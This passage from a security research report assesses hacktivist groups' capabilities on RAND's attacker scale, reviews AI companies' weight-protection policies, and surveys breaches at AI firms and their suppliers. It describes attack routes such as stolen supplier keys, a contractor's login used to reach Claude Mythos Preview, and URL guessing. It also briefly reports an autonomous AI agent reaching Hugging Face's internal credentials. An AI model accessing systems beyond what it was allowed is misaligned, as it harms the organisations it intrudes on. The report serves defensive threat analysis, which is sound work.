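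GhostSec went back to political targets, mainly in Israel. Its first leak after the announcement contained documents and configuration files, which it described as an appetizer for larger hacks. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, it claimed to have compromised more than 100 industrial controllers as well as satellite equipment, according to SC Media's *Israel-Iran conflict fuels hacktivist operations*. Outpost24's *How hacktivist cyber operations surged amid Israeli-Iranian conflict* describes the June claim as a summary of the group's earlier breaches. GhostSec also trains newcomers through a programme called NewBlood, whose chat room has about 100 people.

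GhostSec also kept earning money from hacking. In the interview with Red Hot Cyber, the group said an Italian company had hired it for work in North Macedonia and then against a firm in Sardinia, which GhostSec assumed was the client's competitor. The client stopped answering, so GhostSec went public and promised to reveal names. It said other paid jobs had followed, and that it accepted only work that fitted its motives.

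GhostSec is the only source for this story, but its channel had claimed attacks on two North Macedonian ministries, including the Ministry of Defence, in March 2024. The posts accused the ministries of corruption and negligence and did not mention a client. If those attacks were part of the Italian job, GhostSec had presented paid work as a protest. A client who wanted a company's secrets could hire hacktivists to disguise the theft in the same way.

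### Whether crime made GhostSec more capable

Ransomware arguably left GhostSec stronger. Its members rewrote GhostLocker in a new programming language within weeks of launching it and supported paying customers for months. After giving Stormous a copy of the code, they still had their experience, their savings and presumably some of their contacts, and they kept finding clients.

GhostSec's targets did not become noticeably harder to break into. In 2025 it was still boasting about exposed controllers, the kind of target it had logged in to in 2022. Its most substantial theft, of FANAP's source code, came before its GhostLocker ransomware. Ransomware developers also get little practice at breaking into systems because affiliates do that part, and GhostSec's affiliates went to Stormous.

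Ransomware also rewards finding easy victims more than breaking into a chosen one. Rapid7 compared GhostSec with KillSec and FunkSec, two other hacktivist groups that moved into ransomware, and found that all three had switched from chosen targets to whichever organisations were easy to compromise. It judged that they lacked the sophistication and specialisation of leading gangs such as LockBit.

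On this evidence, GhostSec gained little, and most of what it gained depended on Stormous. Stormous provided a leak site, an audience and some of the labor, but there is no good evidence that it could have broken into a well-defended network either. Of GhostSec's gains, money is the most likely to have lasted.

If crime reliably built lasting skill, a hacktivist group could spend a few years in ransomware and come back able to attack a leading AI company. But a group that can only rent capability has to find the right seller at the right time, and access brokers mostly sell what they happen to have. GhostSec's two advertisements gave the victim's line of business, country and revenue, and a buyer could only accept or decline the offer. That suits a hacktivist who would accept any bank as a target, but one who wants a particular AI developer might wait years for an offer. Such an offer is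 possible, since criminals have breached AI companies.

Governments with far more money than GhostSec ever claimed to have would also bid for a login that led towards a frontier model. US agencies said in a June 2025 notice, published by the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, that Iranian-affiliated hackers had worked directly with ransomware affiliates to encrypt victims' networks and steal from them. Whoever bought the login would still need to hire skilled people for the rest of the theft, and to trust them. GhostSec's Italian client, if it existed, faced public exposure by its own contractors.

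Running a criminal business also gives police more reason to investigate. Σόμπολος (2026), in *Διεθνές δίκτυο χάκερ «KillSec»*, reported in October that Greek authorities were examining devices said to belong to an 18-year-old they suspect of being KillSec's programmer. A group preparing a slow, secret theft would be better off without paying customers who can identify it.

Bribery avoids some of these problems, because a group can choose the company first and then look for an employee to pay. Trend Micro's *What is Hacktivism?* reports that GlorySec, a hacktivist group that opposes Russia and China, said it had $200,000 for insiders. That is more than ten times what GhostSec asked for its Ecuadorian login, but it may be less than a senior engineer at a leading AI company earns in a year. The engineer would risk losing their career and going to prison, and could report the offer instead.

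## Where hacktivist groups fall on the scale of attacker capability

A hacktivist group's skill, money, time and size all affect what it can steal, and the groups described so far varied widely in these factors. Phineas Fisher apparently worked alone for six weeks, while the Cyber Partisans have about a hundred members and volunteers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how attackers might steal frontier models, combines these factors into a single scale for comparing attackers. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies.

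### The five classes

RAND numbers its operational capacity classes OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of AI research ideas.

| Class and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
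| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure; much less for an insider | None for outsiders, significant for an insider |
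| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources as OC4 | Access developed over decades |

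Each definition sets a rough upper limit on capability. An operation belongs in OC2 if one capable person could do about as well in several weeks with $10,000, even if three less capable people did the work. The definitions take precedence over the titles, which RAND offers only as intuitive examples. Neither the titles nor the definitions mention hacktivists. A hacktivist group's level therefore depends on what it can do, rather than on its political motive or fame.

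The scale rates operations, so the same group can receive different ratings for different operations. RAND puts experienced hackers in OC1 when they attack at random, and capable groups in OC2 when they pursue a low-priority target. The same people might reach OC3 if they spent months on one victim.

Attackers in each class can also do everything that those in the classes below can. An OC3 group can still guess a password, and will usually try that before anything harder, so a successful break-in by a simple method does not show how capable the attackers were. Twenty experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed logins, badly configured systems and staff who fall for a trick, because these methods depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. What attackers do after the easy methods fail is better evidence of their class.

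RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, but the distances between them vary greatly. An OC3 operation has ten times as many people as an OC2 operation and a hundred times the budget. The most capable hacktivists fall between the two, so their ratings are easy to dispute.

OC3 is also the most mixed class, covering both ten professionals with no access to the target and a single disgruntled employee with a great deal of access. RAND grouped them because defending robustly against either costs about the same, though the necessary measures only partly overlap. A hacktivist group can therefore move an operation from OC1 or OC2 to OC3 by recruiting an employee with that kind of access, without anyone learning a new skill.

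### Four groups compared

The table below applies the same questions to two GhostSec operations and to the best-documented large operation of each of three other groups. RAND has not rated these groups, so the ratings are judgments based on its definitions.

| | LulzSec and AntiSec | Phineas Fisher | Cyber Partisans | GhostSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Stratfor, 2011 | Hacking Team, 2015 | Aeroflot, 2025 | FANAP, 2023, and the Indonesian railway PT KAI, 2024 |
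| Way in | Access from another hacker | Outdated device at the network's edge; claimed zero-day | A contractor's remote access, with no second login check | Employees' accounts at PT KAI; unknown at FANAP |
| Time inside | About three weeks | 44 days | Two to three months in the final intrusion | About a week at PT KAI, by its own account |
| Data taken | About 200 gigabytes | About 400 gigabytes | 22 terabytes claimed, a few gigabytes published | 20 to 26 gigabytes from FANAP |
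| Did defenders notice? | The FBI knew and warned the firm | No | They removed an earlier intrusion at the contractor, then missed the return | PT KAI did |
| Victim's defences | Weak | Weak | Professional, with basic gaps | Largely unknown |
| Outside help | Another hacker, and a server supplied through an FBI informant | None known | Silent Crow; state help unknown | An alliance with the ransomware gang Stormous |
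| Why they stopped | They chose to wipe the servers | They had taken what they wanted | They chose to destroy systems | PT KAI expelled them |
| Rating | OC2 | OC2, possibly OC3 | OC3 | Mostly OC1, OC2 at best |

LulzSec's early break-ins were close to OC1. Four people broke into HBGary Federal in a weekend, spending almost no money and using techniques that routine precautions would have stopped. The Stratfor break-in was solidly OC2, because it took longer and required Jeremy Hammond's ability to turn access to one database into control of a whole network. Not all of LulzSec's six core members were hackers, and none of their known thefts took ten professionals several months, so OC3 seems too high, although one could argue for it because the group divided the work among specialists. The OC2 rating would be harder to defend if the flaw that Hammond and his associates used on many servers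 turned out to be a zero-day.

GhostSec rates lowest, although it boasted the most. Logging in to industrial controllers with default passwords takes only OC1 capability. Taking source code from FANAP suggests greater capability, but it is hard to judge how much greater without knowing how the group got in. Lack of money does not seem to have held GhostSec back. Its share of one large ransom could have been $60,000, six times the OC2 budget. Yet the group kept attacking the same kinds of target, so it probably lacked the people or the patience to use the money on something harder.

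The Cyber Partisans are the only one of the four groups with a good case for an OC3 rating. Their core members hack full-time, keep access to several networks at once, and regained access to Aeroflot's contractor after defenders had removed them. An OC2 attacker, meaning one person working for several weeks, could not easily do all that. The rating depends more on persistence than technique, because the group mostly adapts well-known tools.

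The Cyber Partisans could reasonably be rated higher or lower. The argument for a higher rating is that they have about as many people as an OC4 operation, though most of the volunteers do not break into anything. OC4 means a hundred experienced professionals working on one operation for a year with up to $10 million and a state's resources. The argument for a lower rating is that only a few members did the hacking in the group's early days, and nobody outside the group knows its budget. If Silent Crow did the difficult parts at Aeroflot, or Ukraine supplied tools, the Cyber Partisans alone might belong nearer OC2.

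### Phineas Fisher and the limits of the scale

Fisher's resources fit OC2 well. Fisher estimated that breaching Hacking Team took 100 hours, roughly a fiftieth of the labour that defines OC3, which is ten professionals working full-time for three months, or about 5,200 hours. Yet Fisher stole the source code of the company's main product, a result one would expect from a good OC3 team.

Hacking Team's poor security explains much of the difference. RAND estimated what each class of attacker could do against an average technology company with only widely available protections. Hacking Team was arguably below that standard, and an attacker with OC2 resources can achieve OC3 results against such a victim.

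The rest may come from skills Fisher already had. RAND notes that one more attack costs far less for states that have already paid to develop their capabilities. The same reasoning applies to individuals. Fisher had broken into Gamma Group a year earlier, and the 100 hours do not include the years it takes to learn to hack. RAND's definitions do allow for expertise, but OC2 includes only one "broadly capable" person, and such people vary enormously in skill.

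The claimed zero-day is the best reason to consider OC3. However, RAND distinguishes finding an individual zero-day from having access to them at scale, and Fisher claimed only one. Finding one is impressive for an individual, but it does not show that Fisher could have found another if the first had failed. OC2 is therefore the better rating, although a scale based on resources will underrate an unusually talented person. Such underrating may become more common as attackers use AI to do the work of extra people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) already lists politically motivated individuals among those caught misusing AI.

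### Famous successes and false claims

All four groups are well known because they succeeded, so they are not representative of hacktivists in general. A typical group in the EU cybersecurity agency's survey belongs in OC1, if it attempts theft at all.

RAND notes that its estimates are for a single operation, and that many attempts raise the chance that one will work. Suppose 50 groups each have a 2% chance of breaking into a company. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A group that succeeded would become famous, and observers would be tempted to credit it with a skill the others lacked, when it may just have been luckier.

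When a company attracts many weak attackers, one of them can still succeed, but the calculation exaggerates the danger to any single company. If 50 groups attack the same network with the same few methods, a defence that stops one will probably stop most of the others.

The ratings could be too low if some thefts remain undiscovered. RAND warns that publicly known attacks are only some of those taking place. The Cyber Partisans said nothing about the Russian health network until a security firm did, and they may have access to better-protected networks that they have not mentioned.

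Derbyshire and colleagues say that many of hacktivists' claims about attacks on industrial systems remain unverified or exaggerated. In 2024, for example, the pro-Ukrainian group OneFist posted pictures and videos of control screens from Russian power plants, implying that it had disrupted electricity generation. Even if the images are genuine, they prove only that someone could see the screens. An exposed login may be enough to see a control screen, but deliberately shutting down a power plant requires knowing how the plant works.

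A rating should therefore use only claims that someone other than the hackers has supported. For Aeroflot, that excludes the hackers' largest claims. The remaining account, that they had access for two to three months and caused widespread damage, still fits OC3, although it comes largely from anonymous sources. GhostSec's rating falls much further without its claims about industrial devices.

### States behind hacktivist names

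A state can also carry out an operation under a hacktivist name, as Russian military intelligence did with Guccifer 2.0 and the Cyber Caliphate. Such an operation is not evidence of what hacktivists can do.

Derbyshire and colleagues devised the Cyber Impact-Alignment-Responsibility Spectrum to sort such cases, plotting each group on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis shows how far the group shares its home state's aims, from opposed through agnostic to aligned. The vertical axis shows the impact of its attacks. Effects that may escalate a conflict (nuisance, disruption, destabilisation and harm to life) are above the centre line. More routine activities (information operations, extortion, theft and intelligence gathering) are below it.

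The scheme adds four degrees of state involvement for groups aligned with a state. A state may tolerate a group by failing to stop it, influence it without giving direct orders, support it with resources or guidance, or control it. The more serious the attacks, the less involved a state has to be to bear responsibility for them. Derbyshire and colleagues would blame a state for the attacks of Predatory Sparrow or CyberAv3ngers, which had physical effects, even if the state had only influenced the group. NoName057(16) causes little more than nuisance, so they would blame its host state only if it supported or controlled the group.

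An attack's impact is distinct from the attacker's capability, and a group can do serious harm with OC1 methods. Derbyshire and colleagues call the CyberAv3ngers attack crude but rate its impact as destabilising because it cut off people's water.

The degrees of state involvement still help in judging how much of a theft to credit to hacktivists. If a state only tolerates or influences a group, the skill is the group's own, though safety from arrest gives it time that other hackers lack. If a state supplies money, tools or access, the operation shows what the group can do with that help but may be weak evidence of what the group could do alone. An operation that a state controls should not count as evidence about hacktivists.

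By this standard, Predatory Sparrow's attacks on three Iranian steelmakers are poor evidence of hacktivist capability. The group says it is independent, and nobody has publicly confirmed a state's involvement, but the attacks required skills that are costly to develop without a sponsor. Fisher's case is less worrying because the evidence for a Russian role is thin. Even if Russia was involved, the OC2 rating would not automatically change, since states also run small, cheap operations, but it would describe a state's operation instead of a hacktivist's.

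The Cyber Partisans do not fit the scheme well. They want to overthrow the government of their home state, Belarus, so they belong on the opposed side of the chart, where Derbyshire and colleagues set no thresholds for state responsibility. But the government most likely to have helped them is Ukraine's, and most of them live in other countries that leave them alone. A scheme that compares hacktivists only with their home or host state can miss help from a third country.

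The theft of model weights would also fit the chart awkwardly. It would count as theft, or as intelligence gathering if a state wanted the model, and both categories are in the half of the chart meant for routine acts. But the loss of a frontier model could matter far more than a two-day water outage. Derbyshire and colleagues say that users should treat the categories flexibly, and this case would require it.

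### How AI companies classify hacktivists

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names hacktivists among the attackers it tries to stop. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The security safeguards, called the ASL-3 Security Standard, aim to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

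The attackers in scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees (with some exceptions), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, as well as about ten unnamed non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new kinds of attack using zero-days. None of the four groups rated above clearly meets that description, but a hacktivist group with enough help from a state could. Anthropic's promise to withstand hacktivists therefore covers a group like GhostSec and probably the Cyber Partisans, but not every group that calls itself hacktivist.

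Hacktivists stayed on the list in 2026. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained the standard, in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May, according to a version history from Anthropic (2026). In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had dropped the old policy's specific lists of required controls because they were too rigid, but kept ASL-3 as a level of protection. It still described its programme as protecting weights against most non-state attackers, including hacktivists. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's next report, found that hacktivists were still in scope.

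Anthropic's explanation for leaving the strongest attackers out of scope has changed. In 2025 it said that further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to the harm these attackers could already do. In February 2026 it said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment in security than it had yet made. By August, according to the commentary, it said that no frontier AI developer could meet that standard. The later explanation is more worrying because it no longer depends on the stolen model being of little use to the thief.

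OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have policies for protecting model weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and ten other companies' policies. METR identifies weight security as a common element and describes it as measures to keep unauthorised actors from getting the weights, a description that covers teenagers and intelligence services alike. Anthropic also specifies which attackers it does not expect to stop, which makes its list more useful for judging the threat from hacktivists.

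The most important exclusion for hacktivists concerns insiders. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to its version history, it widened the exclusion on 14 May, the month it activated ASL-3, to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill, as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Insiders without such access count as basic and remain in scope.

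ASL-3 therefore covers the outside professionals in RAND's OC3 but not all of the insiders, since RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. Anthropic says it protects against hacktivists but not sophisticated insiders, and an engineer who could request access to the weights and wanted to release them for a political cause would be both.

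## Thefts at AI companies that stopped short of model weights

No outsider is publicly known to have broken into an AI company and copied the weights of a frontier model. Outsiders have stolen many other things from these companies since 2023, mostly through a supplier or an ordinary staff system. None of the attackers is known to have been a hacktivist. Some were criminals, some were enthusiasts, and the rest have not been publicly identified. But hacktivists could use many of the same routes, so the thefts are good evidence of what they could reach.

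### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the information came from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, and that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of frontier AI companies, lists the breach among the industry's notable lapses.

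The hacker's identity and method are unknown. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person with no known backing read researchers' conversations at a leading AI company. But we cannot place the operation on RAND's scale without knowing how the hacker got in.

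The public learned of the theft more than a year later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter, whereas a hacktivist would have announced it at once. Companies may be keeping quiet about similar thefts.

### Strangers using Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to a few dozen organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an anonymous source and documents, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

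One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that the group found the model by guessing its location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. The head of one security company told SiliconANGLE that the group had relied on a contractor, a URL pattern and "a Day-One guess".

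These people seem to have been enthusiasts. They used the model regularly for two weeks but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice them. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

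The group did not copy Mythos's weights, although some headlines said it had "leaked" the model. It could send requests to the model and read the answers, as a customer can, and Anthropic could stop this by closing an account. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard concerns the theft of weights, so a company could fully meet it even while unauthorized users had access to its most restricted model.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. A hacktivist would need to persuade only one of them to share a login. But the login would have limited use in a public campaign, because publishing anything the model wrote could alert Anthropic and lead it to end the access.

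Anthropic had also accidentally exposed some of its own material a few weeks earlier, which anyone could have read without breaking in. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company was ready to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models for other businesses and helps them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had read the settings of testing jobs in some customers' accounts. The settings contained API keys, which programs use like passwords to log in to other programs. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access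 to customers' models or datasets.

A month later, after an outside investigation, Fireworks said the attackers had also reached account and billing information and, for a few accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks has not explained how the attackers got its credentials.

The second breach began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Someone attacked the provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach those machines and run a program there. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter. 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks detected the intrusion on the day it happened.

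Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group that hacks for money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Greig also describes the second breach's attackers as cybercriminals, but Fireworks has not said who they were. The company links the breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

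Criminals who sell access to models have little reason to steal weights. A working key lets them sell the use of a model that runs on someone else's hardware, whereas they would have to pay for hardware to run stolen weights. Also, most of the models at Fireworks were versions of ones that anyone can download. So although the attackers took no frontier model, this is poor evidence that they could not have taken one from a company that had one.

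The "incomplete models" are the closest any of these thefts came to model weights. 杨 describes them as unfinished weights belonging to a small number of customers. Fireworks has not named the customers, and "incomplete" could mean partly trained or only partly copied. Fireworks' customers usually start from open-weight models, so much of what the attackers took may already have been public, with only the customers' own adjustments secret. Even so, criminals apparently reached some private weights because the owners had stored them with a supplier. A frontier developer that stored its weights with a supplier would also depend on that supplier's security.

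### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Uber, Notion and Cursor traced breaches of their data to Fireworks. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

On 7 October, the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details in a cloud environment that Uber had built for its supplier. Uber's alerts did not go off. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports at least 7,870 people affected in three US states.

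Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had transcripts of users' conversations with its AI assistant stolen. In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion says that the theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces and that most transcripts had no label identifying their author or origin. Fireworks, which stored data for Notion, told the company on 2 November that attackers had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks on the morning of 3 November and deleted everything it had stored there on 4 November. Fireworks did not warn Notion until 6 November that the attackers might also have customer data.

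杨 reports that Fireworks' service for running models keeps no data by default, and that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from it. Notion's transcripts were exposed anyway, apparently because Notion had also sent copies to a separate Fireworks service, which stored them and sorted them for a feature that showed customers how they used AI.

The attack on Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, went furthest. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) summarises the company's findings. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area the two companies shared. An attacker obtained the key and copied records of AI agents' work for Cursor's users, mostly from 2025. Some of the records still contained keys to several online services that Cursor's staff used. The attacker could read email, customer support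 data and archives of source code that Cursor did not use in its finished product.

On 29 October the attacker used another stolen login to put a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for eleven hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the program tried to open a lasting back door on users' computers, but errors in the code would have stopped it from working on most of them.

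Cursor's case is the most useful of the three for judging what hacktivists could do. The attacker began with read-only access to old files at a supplier and ended up in the company's email, which a hack-and-leak group would want to reach. Cursor's account describes no step that required a zero-day. The attacker needed only the patience to search stolen files for keys and try them. One capable person could do that in a few weeks, which would put this part of the attack in OC2.

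### Other suppliers

OpenAI lost data in a breach at Mixpanel, a supplier it used to analyse traffic on its website, according to its *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The breach affected people who used OpenAI's developer platform and a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests. OpenAI did not identify the attacker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had reached its internal datasets and credentials. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the three suppliers of developer tools disclosed hacks in early November 2026, when hackers were collecting AI access tokens in bulk.

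Attackers who want only a company's documents or data, not its model, can target its weakest supplier, though they may not get much from any one supplier. Mixpanel held data about OpenAI's users and Mercor held information about Anthropic's practices, but neither is known to have held a frontier model. Small thefts can still add up, as when the Mercor data helped strangers find Mythos.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

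Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how companies might protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that stole the latest methods could save years of work.

A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers and let most employees use the model without being able to copy it. It cannot restrict know-how in the same way, because researchers need to share ideas to work. The same idea may be in code on a developer's laptop, a design document, a chat channel and the memories of everyone who attended a meeting. Someone can reveal it in a conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

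Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts they consulted thought that attackers of every class, from amateurs to the strongest states, could readily exploit people, for example by recruiting an employee or listening to one who talks too freely at a conference. Technical controls alone cannot prevent this.

The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that fewer people and machines hold all of it. The first steps are ordinary good practice. Protection against the strongest attackers could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, all of which would slow research. They say a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 of RAND's five security levels and its insights only at level 2, if it judged that attackers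 were more likely to target the weights. A group like the Cyber Partisans could then steal the company's research ideas but would have little chance of getting the model.

Their study concerns research know-how, but much of the reasoning also applies to a company's other documents. Lawyers, press officers, recruiters and outside consultants all need to read some of them, and none of these people needs to copy weights. Documents are also easier to move because they are smaller. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network at once, which is a serious obstacle to someone trying to move two terabytes. A damaging memo may take up less space than a photograph, and an employee could also take a photograph of it.

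### What a hack-and-leak group would want most

The table ranks six targets by both their value to a political campaign and how easy they are to reach. The order is a judgment, and it would be different for a group with an unusual cause.

| Rank | Target | Value to a campaign | Who holds it | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff chat and email | High: it shows what managers knew and said in private | Every employee, plus suppliers of business software | OpenAI's forum; Cursor's email |
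| 2 | Safety and policy documents | High, especially if they contradict public statements | Research, legal, policy and press staff | Anthropic's accidental exposure of material on Mythos |
| 3 | Training-data records | High for writers, artists and data workers | Data teams and outside contractors | Mercor, though what it lost on training data is unclear |
| 4 | User conversations | Mixed: they embarrass the company but expose its users | The company and some suppliers | Notion's AI transcripts |
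| 5 | Source code | Usually low | Developers and their tools | Cursor's archives; Anthropic's accidental exposure of Claude Code |
| 6 | Research know-how | Low for the public, high for rivals and states | Researchers, and most systems they use | OpenAI's forum |

Staff chat and email come first because a group can steal them and look for a scandal afterwards, as happened at HBGary Federal. A single document, such as one showing that a company had ignored its own safety tests, could do more damage than a thousand emails, but an intruder has to know that it exists and where to find it. Many of these documents will be attached to emails anyway.

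Records of training data would interest people who believe a company used their work without permission, and can matter a great deal in court. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books the company had downloaded. The authors did not need leaked records because the court could order the company to hand them over. People who cannot afford a lawsuit, such as poorly paid data workers, might gain more from a leak.

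User conversations would rank higher on ease of theft alone, because companies send copies to suppliers, as Notion did. Stealing these conversations would suit a group that wanted to frighten customers away or, like LulzSec, to amuse itself, but a group that claims to defend the public would have trouble justifying the release of private material.

Source code and know-how are less valuable to hacktivists than other data because few people can understand them and they rarely reveal wrongdoing. But Phineas Fisher and GhostSec took source code from surveillance companies, whose products were themselves scandalous. A hacktivist who sees an AI model as scandalous might also value its code more, or use the code to plan another attack.

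### Why documents may serve a cause better than weights

Most political campaigns against an AI company need evidence that it lied, broke a law or concealed a risk it took. Journalists can start searching a stolen email archive for that evidence the day they receive it, but model weights contain nothing they can quote.

News organisations in the United States also have some legal protection when they use stolen material. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public matter and the host had played no part in recording it. The ruling did not protect the person who made the recording, and it would not protect the hackers.

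A leak may help a claimant in court even if the judge will not admit the stolen copy. The claimant can use it to identify which documents to request, and the company would then have to produce the originals or explain why it could not. A regulator can do the same. Copies obtained this way also remove the suspicion that someone altered the files.

Many stolen archives turn out to be dull, however. Fisher said the emails taken from Turkey's ruling party were worthless. A group may not know what it has until months after the theft. Employees who want to expose wrongdoing can also go to a regulator or a journalist themselves. They can explain what a document means and leave out the private details of people who did nothing wrong.

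### Harm to users and staff

People with no say in a company's decisions would suffer much of the harm from such a leak. The drivers whose licence details the attackers took from Uber had probably never heard of Fireworks. Notion told affected customers to treat their conversations as exposed and to change any password or key they had pasted into a chat. It could tell most of them that the transcripts' labels contained no names, but people also mention names, employers and illnesses in the text.

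A public archive of an AI company's email could also expose its engineers to the kind of harassment that followed Jeremy Hammond's leak from Arizona's state police. A publisher can reduce this danger by limiting who sees the files, as DDoSecrets did with the Russian Orthodox charity's emails, but that protection is lost if hackers publish everything at once.

Research discussions can also reveal technical insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen insights could save adversaries years of work, and that some could make dangerous capabilities easier to build. At an AI company, messages about a safety scandal may be in the same channels as messages about new training methods. If a group published the whole archive out of fear of powerful AI, it could help the company's rivals build that AI sooner.

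## Publishing model weights as a political act

Documents suit most campaigns against an AI company better than weights do, but some hacktivists might still want to give the public the model itself. People have already leaked smaller models. The best-known are NovelAI's image generator in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Only the NovelAI leak began with a break-in, and none of the leakers is known to have made a political demand.

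### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories. On 3 October 2022 its developer, Anlatan, added an anime-style image generator. Anlatan had made it by further training Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download. Three days after the launch, hackers attacked Anlatan's server and released the new model with the code for training it, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023).

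Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror* reproduces the hackers' note. Under the slogan "One for all, and all for one", the hackers asked people to keep sharing the files so that they would stay available. They said they had removed login credentials from the stolen code, which criminals rarely do. They gave no reason for the attack and signed as "Anonymous", which may mean little because it is also the default name for everyone who posts on the message board 4chan. Genius-Society's own explanation is that the service was expensive even though NovelAI had built it on a free model.

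The model was small. The copy of its main file in SurpassHR's *ModelBackup* is 4.27 gigabytes, about the size of a film. Anlatan (2022) asked the code-sharing site GitHub in November to remove a repository, or project folder, that linked to the stolen files, and 23 copies of that repository. Anlatan had caught the same user distributing its model once before. SurpassHR's copy was still online about two years after its upload.

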